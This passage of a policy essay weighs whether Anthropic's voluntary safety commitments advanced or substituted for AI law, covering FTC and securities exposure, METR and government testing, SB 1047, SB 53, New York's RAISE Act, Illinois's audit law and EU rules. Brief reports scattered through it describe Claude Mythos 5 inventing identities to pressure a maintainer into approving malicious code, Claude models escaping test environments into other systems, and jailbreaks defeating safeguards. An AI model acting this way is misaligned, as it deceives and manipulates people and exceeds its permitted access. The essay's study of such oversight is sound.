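These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company might protect its weights well and, for good security reasons, disclose nothing about it. The study also could not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. But if researchers who reviewed hundreds of documents could not tell whether most of the companies had kept a promise about security, a congressional office is unlikely to do better.

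Even finding the promises can be difficult. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed several of its White House commitments from its website, which a watchdog group called the Midas Project had noticed. Anthropic said only after this outside complaint that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them.

### How a promise can acquire legal force

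A company can face legal penalties for breaking a promise it made voluntarily. American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled by accepting an order that governed its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

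CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

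The law against deceptive business practices works best on statements of fact. If Anthropic told customers that a safeguard was running when it was not, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. Goals that the company has labeled "not hard commitments" are much harder to break. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it has usually deceived nobody, so the FTC probably could not punish Anthropic for publishing version 3.0. Even the failure on the contractor platforms fits this law poorly, because customers did not use those platforms. Most of the people a biological weapon might kill are not Anthropic's customers either.

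Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public creates another legal risk. A company is liable to people who buy its shares if its registration statement contains an important falsehood, even an innocent one. That gives Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate about matters such as its AI research threshold.

Courts distinguish between concrete claims and general aspirations. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a shareholder suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which it considered aspirational. By contrast, after an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders who said the company had misled them about safety obtained a $265 million settlement.

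Securities law compensates investors, who might also lose money from a long pause. The law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace firm promises with vague ones. A few newer laws require developers to follow the safety policies they publish. But Anthropic handles some of its legal duties in a separate compliance document, so a legislator cannot assume that those laws cover everything in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

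### Whether weak promises help the case for law

Premise 3 holds up well against this record. Anthropic's commitments have produced real safeguards and unusual candor, but they would not make the company stop when doing so was expensive. If legislators have relied on these commitments, the critics' argument becomes more serious, because the public has given up a possible law in exchange for promises the company could withdraw.

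The same weakness could also help get a law passed. Version 3.4 says that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. A bill's sponsor could quote this as an admission by the company with the best reputation for safety that voluntary policies are not enough. GovAI similarly argues that Anthropic's own logic implies it should push harder for regulation than it has.

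This works only if legislators notice. An admission by the company might be more persuasive than the accusations in Kolcava's experiment, but someone still has to use it. There is no record of Schatz or Kim mentioning that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause when Warner's bill came up in September.

Someone who knows only that Anthropic has a safety policy may assume that it still works as it did in 2023, or as people thought it did then. So the weakened RSP probably strengthens the case for legislation mainly among people who follow AI policy closely, and it may still reassure everyone else.

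The November delay shows how easily one message can be reported without the other. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also suggested that new legislation could let a federal center decide when a pause in training is warranted. Johnson's article covered both points, but its headline mentioned only the delay. The headline of Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also mentioned only the delay.

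## Outside testing of Anthropic's models

Most of what the public knows about whether Anthropic keeps its promises comes from Anthropic. The company's best answer to that problem is to let outsiders test its models, which is the first contribution to weigh under premise 4. Outside testing could bring binding rules closer by developing the methods and training the staff a regulator would need. It could also make such rules look unnecessary, especially if legislators assume that a tester can stop a dangerous release, a power no outside tester of Anthropic's models has had.

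### Government tests

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. It could not order a company to adopt them or to delay a model. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding, so Anthropic could have stopped cooperating without penalty.

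The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that October. They tested its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, so the institutes were willing to publish unflattering results about a company that had given them access. But they published their findings four weeks after the release, when customers were already using the model, and no rule had required Anthropic to fix the weakness before releasing it.

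Government testers have also changed how Anthropic protects its models. In September 2025 the company said that American and British government teams had attacked successive versions of its classifiers and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden questions. Anthropic redesigned part of the system as a result. The public knows about this work mainly because the company chose to describe it.

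Trump's executive order of June 2026 kept early government access to AI models voluntary. According to BBB National Programs, developers may give the government limited access to an advanced model for a short period before release so that officials can assess the risks to national security and cybersecurity. Developers that take part get no legal protection in return. The public is less likely to see the results of a national security assessment than those of a joint scientific report.

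Within days of the order, officials forced two Anthropic models offline, but they used export controls and were acting on a warning from Amazon. BBB National Programs points out that accountability, unlike review, requires standards for judging a company's conduct. Without such standards, officials who dislike a test result have to persuade the company or use a power that Congress designed for something else.

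### Evaluators inside the company

The nonprofit evaluator METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before release is inadequate, because the company's own staff may already be using it for research. METR's access to Anthropic has since grown. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

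In May METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey. METR objected to its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also thought the company had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly accelerates research without fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

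Anthropic kept substantial control over at least some of this work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication and redact any part of their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But a veto right makes even published reviews weaker evidence, because readers cannot tell whether the company suppressed others.

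The terms improved in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", which Amodei had promised the month before. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish but can still require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

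Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). None of these evaluators can stop a release. The blogger Gyges points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

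### What METR found in November

The first large product of this closer access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data. They did not try the unreleased models themselves, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they did not ask to.

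Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and they confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even if employees do work that much faster, Anthropic's overall progress may speed up by less, because they still have to wait for training runs.

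METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave a ratio of 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled.

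METR had further reasons for settling on about two, but the public cannot examine most of them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. That right was broader than the one Anthropic had described in October, perhaps because the work began before the new terms. The narrower October terms might not have helped much, since details of how a company trains its models could easily fall within the categories they allowed it to redact.

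Anthropic said that the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, because anyone who worries about the pace of AI should not want every developer to learn how to go faster. But the same information is worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and outsiders cannot judge how much of the secrecy serves safety.

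Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. This division is one of the more useful things an outsider could ask about at a company that says safety comes first, but METR could not require Anthropic to answer.

The criticism of the August risk report shows what private access can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more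 informative than "less than two".

Readers could not have known from the public report that Anthropic was less certain in private. The discrepancy was also relevant to the early warning threshold in the company's safety policy, which METR thought the July models might already have crossed. Five days after METR's findings, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The findings may have hastened the announcement, but the timing alone is not enough to show that they did.

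### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cited banking as a precedent when he proposed embedded evaluators in September, and Anthropic repeated the comparison when it announced the METR team. Regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. Karpf objects that the examiners are there only because the government requires them, and that this kind of monitoring does not work without the threat of heavy fines. He compares the plan to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

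METR has much less power over Anthropic than bank examiners have over a bank. American law lets examiners inspect a bank's records without the bank's consent, and regulators can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR sees only the records that Anthropic agrees to show it. The nuclear industry's institute had more leverage than METR because operators knew that a federal regulator could act on its criticism.

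METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish its findings while they must keep their reports confidential. But examiners don't need publicity because they can give orders. Publicity is METR's only sanction, so redactions weaken it much more than secrecy weakens an examiner. A regulator with legal powers could read Anthropic's most sensitive evidence, keep it from rival developers and still act on it. Anthropic's reason for the redactions, if it is a good one, is therefore also an argument for a government inspector.

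Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects evaluators on much lower pay to eventually apply for them. Paying evaluators more would not solve the problem if the money came from people with a stake in Anthropic. Arthur Andersen depended on Enron for fees, but METR took no payment for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR had also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

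The worry about jobs is better founded. One member of the assessment team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work. Gyges adds that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR shares a research center with some of them, and that the legal standard for accountants would probably disqualify it from auditing Anthropic. Federal law deals with part of this problem in banking by making senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. METR and Anthropic could agree to the same rule without waiting for Congress.

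Karpf still goes too far in saying that monitoring doesn't work without the force of government. METR has twice published serious criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, and the second time it revealed something the company had left out. But this monitoring depends on Anthropic's continued tolerance. METR notes that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

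Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that a regulator would not yet know what to require. Cotra (2026) gives the best version of this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about the danger are too vague to verify. She therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Companies and independent scientists could use it to develop technical standards, which could then be enforced across the industry. Publication would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the companies.

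Public bodies are already gaining some of the skills needed to test models. METR works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony on AI incidents to the US Senate the day after Trump and the companies signed the White House accord. Testing the newest models safely also takes practice. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that during a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

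But Cotra's argument depends on publication, and the November assessment fell well short of the standard she had set in September. METR's staff learned a great deal that they cannot pass on. The reply to Karpf is therefore stronger on the skills testers gain than on the evidence they can share, and a regulator who wanted to base a standard on METR's work would still have to ask Anthropic for most of the facts.

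### Step or substitute

So far, the United States has had outside testing instead of mandatory review, but it is much less clear that the testing has kept mandatory review from happening.

The best evidence that outside testing has helped legitimize self-governance comes from 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including the California bill that Newsom vetoed a month later. His veto message cited federal work, including the institute's developing guidance on national security risks, but not its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so he was relying on the institute's general work more than on any company's cooperation. Still, having a federal body studying the problem helped him explain why California should wait.

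No part of voluntary testing has become a federal duty so far, which is evidence against the view that it leads to mandatory review. Federal policy has moved the other way. *Beyond Training* records that Biden's reporting requirement is gone, and Trump's order left early access optional. Warner's bill in September would have made early access compulsory, which shows that legislators can use existing practice as a template. Cruz blocked the bill without citing the existing tests, so its failure is not evidence that testing prevented a law.

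Europe comes closer to what Anthropic's defenders hope for, because METR's expertise there supports an office that has binding rules to enforce. But the European Union had adopted those rules by the summer of 2024, before most of this testing took place, so voluntary testing did not bring them about, though it may make them work better.

Anthropic deserves some credit under premise 4 for giving evaluators better access than any American law requires, and for Amodei's proposal in November to require embedded evaluators by law. How much credit it deserves depends on what such a law would add. If Congress copied the October terms, developers would have to admit evaluators, but the evaluators still could not demand a document or delay a release.

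## How company safety policies became transparency laws

Legislators have gone further in requiring published safety policies than in requiring outside testing. Since September 2025, the governors of California, New York and Illinois have signed laws that require the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety policy. This is the strongest reply to the critics, because the legislators required what companies were already doing instead of treating it as a reason not to legislate. But California's legislature had earlier passed a much stricter bill, after softening it partly at Anthropic's request.

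### SB 1047 and what Anthropic asked for

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol much like Anthropic's RSP. Anthropic decides whether its RSP is good enough, but early versions of the bill gave much of that judgment to the state. Under those versions, a protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, a new Frontier Model Division would write guidance, and California could sue for large penalties before any harm occurred.

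In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill in its current form, but would if legislators made all of its requested changes. Its main objection was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. The RSP was less than a year old, and Anthropic had found many ambiguities when first applying it to a product. A new agency with no experience of building frontier models might therefore require the wrong precautions. Anthropic wanted companies to design and publish their own protocols. A developer with a poor protocol would then be more likely to be liable if a catastrophe happened. Anthropic called this liability "the core of the proposal".

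Wiener accepted many of the requests in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for a group that campaigned for the bill, lists the changes. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the version the legislature passed.

| Anthropic's request | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave its main duties to an existing agency overseen by a nine-member board |
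| Before any harm, penalize only dishonesty, failure to publish or implement a protocol, and imminent catastrophic risk | Limited most penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek court orders earlier |
| Let the quality of a protocol affect liability | Added this |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed the perjury penalty |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing | Dropped them |
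| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
| Exclude contractors' staff from whistleblower protection | Kept them, with lighter duties for contractors |

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The penalty for a violation that caused harm could reach 10% of the value of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. Even for the cheapest models covered, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million.

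On August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though Anthropic was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). The company still worried that audits and court orders could let the state intervene too early. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) noted that the letter did not endorse the bill. The final Senate vote was 29 to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it covered only the largest models.

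Critics have good evidence that Anthropic helped to weaken the bill. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* credits the company with the change that stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, described this as loosening legal liability. CalMatters (2024) reported that Ari Kagan, a co-sponsor, thought removing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay for damage that far exceeds its assets.

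The defenders can point out that Kagan still wanted the bill to pass and that Wiener called the amendments he had accepted "very reasonable". The attorney general could still have asked a court to stop dangerous conduct before anyone was harmed. Some of the August changes also strengthened the bill. For example, they would have required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports with only limited redactions, and set binding rules for auditors.

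The veto weakens both accounts. Anthropic had argued that removing unnecessary burdens would win the bill wider support, but Governor Newsom vetoed the softer version anyway. He was even less likely to sign a stricter version, so Anthropic's requests probably did not keep the bill from becoming law, and they mattered more as a preview of the next one.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend an approach, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support the bill. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

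The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

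Much of the law follows what Anthropic was already doing, as the table shows.

| Subject | Anthropic's earlier practice | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Published the RSP from 2023 and could break it without a specific penalty | Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, or face a fine |
| Revisions | Published new versions with explanations | Publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
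| New models | Published system cards describing tests and limitations | Publish risk summaries by the time of release, in a system card if the developer prefers |
| Models in internal use | Chose what to disclose | Send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Chose what to disclose | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
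| Staff concerns | Let staff report breaches of the RSP anonymously | Protect safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, including to the attorney general |
| Safeguards | Required specific protections at specific capability levels | Describe the safeguards, with no minimum standard |

The legislature's reasons count directly against premise 2. In its findings, it acknowledged that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but concluded that reporting had to be mandatory because not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, likewise says that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". These legislators knew that companies were doing some of this work voluntarily and used that as an argument for a law. Anthropic's defenders would expect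 findings like these, although the findings do not single out the company.

The whistleblower clauses go beyond existing company practice. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. However, these protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

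SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them about its safeguards if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe, a requirement Wiener's office also describes as a world first. Other incidents count only if they involve death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. In 2026, Claude models left their test environments and entered other organizations' systems. SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report this unless the deception clause applied.

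The law also falls short of its own findings, which call for "standardized" reporting. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) says that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and that existing model cards vary widely. Readers may therefore be unable to compare companies' risk assessments.

According to the same analysis, legislators tried to satisfy opponents by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. The analysis names several trade groups as opponents and Anthropic as a supporter, so it gives no reason to blame Anthropic for these changes. Still, Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the date of the narrowed version. The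 endorsement said regulators should be able to update the rules as AI advances, although legislators had just removed a power of that kind.

SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic wanted in 2024. Under the law, companies decide what their policies contain, contractors' staff lose the special whistleblower protections, and developers have 15 days to report most incidents. KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, fairly summarizes what critics dislike about it.

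But SB 53 leaves out the liability that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes Wiener's summary, "No liability." In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had listed three essential elements of a good law, including incentives to make safety plans effective. It warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies for breaking their own policies, but not for having weak ones. By Anthropic's 2024 standard, the bill lacked an essential element, and Anthropic's 2025 list of desirable improvements did not mention liability.

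In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough" but had felt like all that was politically possible. The veto of SB 1047 makes this explanation believable, though it is also convenient for Anthropic, which would have shared in the liability.

Anthropic gave SB 53 an early test in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. When it endorsed the bill, the company had warned that without such a law, competition could tempt developers to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. SB 53 requires developers to keep disclosing, but they can still weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. Like securities law, it even gives a company's lawyers a reason to delete ambitious promises.

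### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version went further than California's law by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the legislature also initially passed an audit requirement. Anthropic had no official position at the time, but its co-founder Jack Clark publicly complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. A sponsor replied that the bill did not apply to those companies.

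Governor Kathy Hochul then asked for a weaker law. Her stated reason, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that her proposals followed lobbying by the technology industry. Hochul signed the original bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the law into line with SB 53. They removed the ban on risky releases, and the Stern Center says the audit requirement disappeared after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

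New York's final law is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts the maximum penalty for repeat violations at $3 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had asked for this kind of flexibility in California. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

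Amodei lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, but does not describe what the company did while Hochul was cutting the bill back. Until that is known, Anthropic deserves less credit for RAISE than for SB 53, which it endorsed publicly before the legislature's final vote.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027, that the audit requirement takes effect a year later, and that penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

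The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

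This gives auditors a legal right to documents that METR can see only with Anthropic's permission. However, auditors check whether the developer has met its disclosure duties and followed its own framework, not whether its models are safe enough. A company with a vague framework could easily pass, and auditors have no power to stop a release.

Anthropic's role in Illinois supports its defenders' case. The Stern Center says the technology lobby campaigned fiercely against the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part. The Daily Herald reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, a group called Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. They clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect confidential information. Anthropic's requests were consistent with its position in 2024, when it worried that vague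 rules for auditors would distract them from safety. This time the audits stayed in the bill, and the company supported the law.

The audits required less change from Anthropic than from some of its rivals, because version 2.2 of the RSP had already promised a roughly annual outside review of whether the company was following the policy's main procedures. Illinois made that kind of review mandatory for every large developer.

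### The European code of practice

The European Union started with a law, the AI Act, which imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models. Independent experts then wrote a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet those duties. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must still comply and show this in some other way. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and lets the European Commission order a model off the market. These enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

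The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories must write a safety framework, assess severe risks, and report to the European AI Office on each model and on serious incidents. Most of these steps were already familiar from company safety policies.

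Signatories also commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable, using criteria they have set in advance. SB 53 contains nothing comparable. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code. It is therefore committed in Europe not to proceed with a model whose risks it considers unacceptable, even though its own policy no longer promises a pause. The commitment is weaker than it sounds because the company chooses the criteria, but a regulator can challenge them.

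OpenAI and Google signed too, but xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused, so Anthropic's signature was a real choice. The company deserves little credit for the binding rules themselves, which the Union had already adopted. Still, the code is good evidence that legislators can draw on company practice without leaving companies to police themselves. Wiener's office points out that the European disclosures go privately to a government agency, whereas California's are less detailed but public. A regulator can act on details that are never published, while public disclosures help outsiders notice when it has missed something.

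### Whether the first law sets a ceiling

New York provides the best evidence that codification can limit later laws. Its legislators had passed a stricter bill and then accepted one that followed California's SB 53. Without SB 53, Governor Hochul would have had no milder law to copy. But SB 53 wasn't the only reason legislators accepted the milder bill, since the industry was lobbying for cuts and Hochul could have refused to sign the stricter one. Without a compromise, New York might have ended up with a stricter law or, like California in 2024, with a veto.

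Illinois, whose law demands more than SB 53, is the best evidence on the other side. Little more than three months after Hochul signed the amendments, the Illinois governor signed a law that kept the common template and added audits. Reusing familiar clauses probably helped, because legislators could concentrate on the new requirement. Warner's bill in Congress would have gone further still by creating a federal board that could set standards, but it failed.

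The three state laws are nevertheless much weaker than SB 1047. None of them forbids the release of a dangerous model, requires developers to be able to shut one down, or makes them liable for the harm their models cause. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue threshold for a large developer. The parts of SB 1047 that survived were mostly practices that leading companies already followed, which fits Holden Karnofsky's observation that such practices are much easier to require. If he is right, Anthropic made it harder for legislators to require pauses when it removed its own promise to pause.

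Anthropic has asked for increasingly strong regulation. In its August 2024 letter, it said that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. In 2026, Amodei proposed that qualified third parties be required to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. If Anthropic had wanted regulation to stop at SB 53, it would have had little reason to call the law inadequate and propose something much stronger.

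Critics can reply that a proposal doesn't bind a company as a law does, and that Anthropic asked for less when a strict bill was close to passing. In 2024 it objected to letting the state impose penalties before a catastrophe had occurred, and the following year Clark objected that RAISE was too broad. Both times Anthropic could say that the science was immature, which was true but would have been true of any early law. Its support for the audits in the Illinois bill is better evidence that its position changed, because the bill became law and will constrain Anthropic itself.

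The first law's thresholds can also carry over into later proposals that use them for a different purpose. Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 uses the same damage and casualty figures as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In California, a developer must describe how it manages risks of that size, but the federal draft would use the figures to determine when the government could block a model. A threshold that works well for disclosure may be too high for deciding when to block a model.

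### Federal preemption

Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Anthropic opposed this moratorium, and Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that it was too blunt and would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. SB 53 became law after the moratorium failed (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). Had the moratorium passed, California would probably have been unable to enforce SB 53.

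Republican leaders tried again late in 2025 to add federal preemption to the annual defense bill, but failed. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Hochul still signed RAISE about a week later, and the order did not deter Pritzker either. Preemption came up again in September 2026, when senators negotiating an AI safety bill wanted it to override state laws.

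Anthropic has consistently said that it would prefer a single federal standard but that states should not wait for one. In 2024 it told Newsom that it feared Congress would not act in time. Its opposition to the moratorium helped keep state legislation possible, which counts in its favor under premise 4. The vote against the moratorium was nearly unanimous, however, so it is hard to say how much difference the company made.

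It is less clear what Anthropic would accept in exchange for a federal law. In his 2025 article, Amodei suggested that a national transparency standard could replace the state laws. A federal standard would protect people in the many states that have no such law and give companies a single set of requirements. But a national version of SB 53 that overrode the states could eliminate New York's power to write new rules and end the Illinois audits before the first one took place. If the federal law let states require more, both could continue.

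## Presenting catastrophic AI risk as a national security problem

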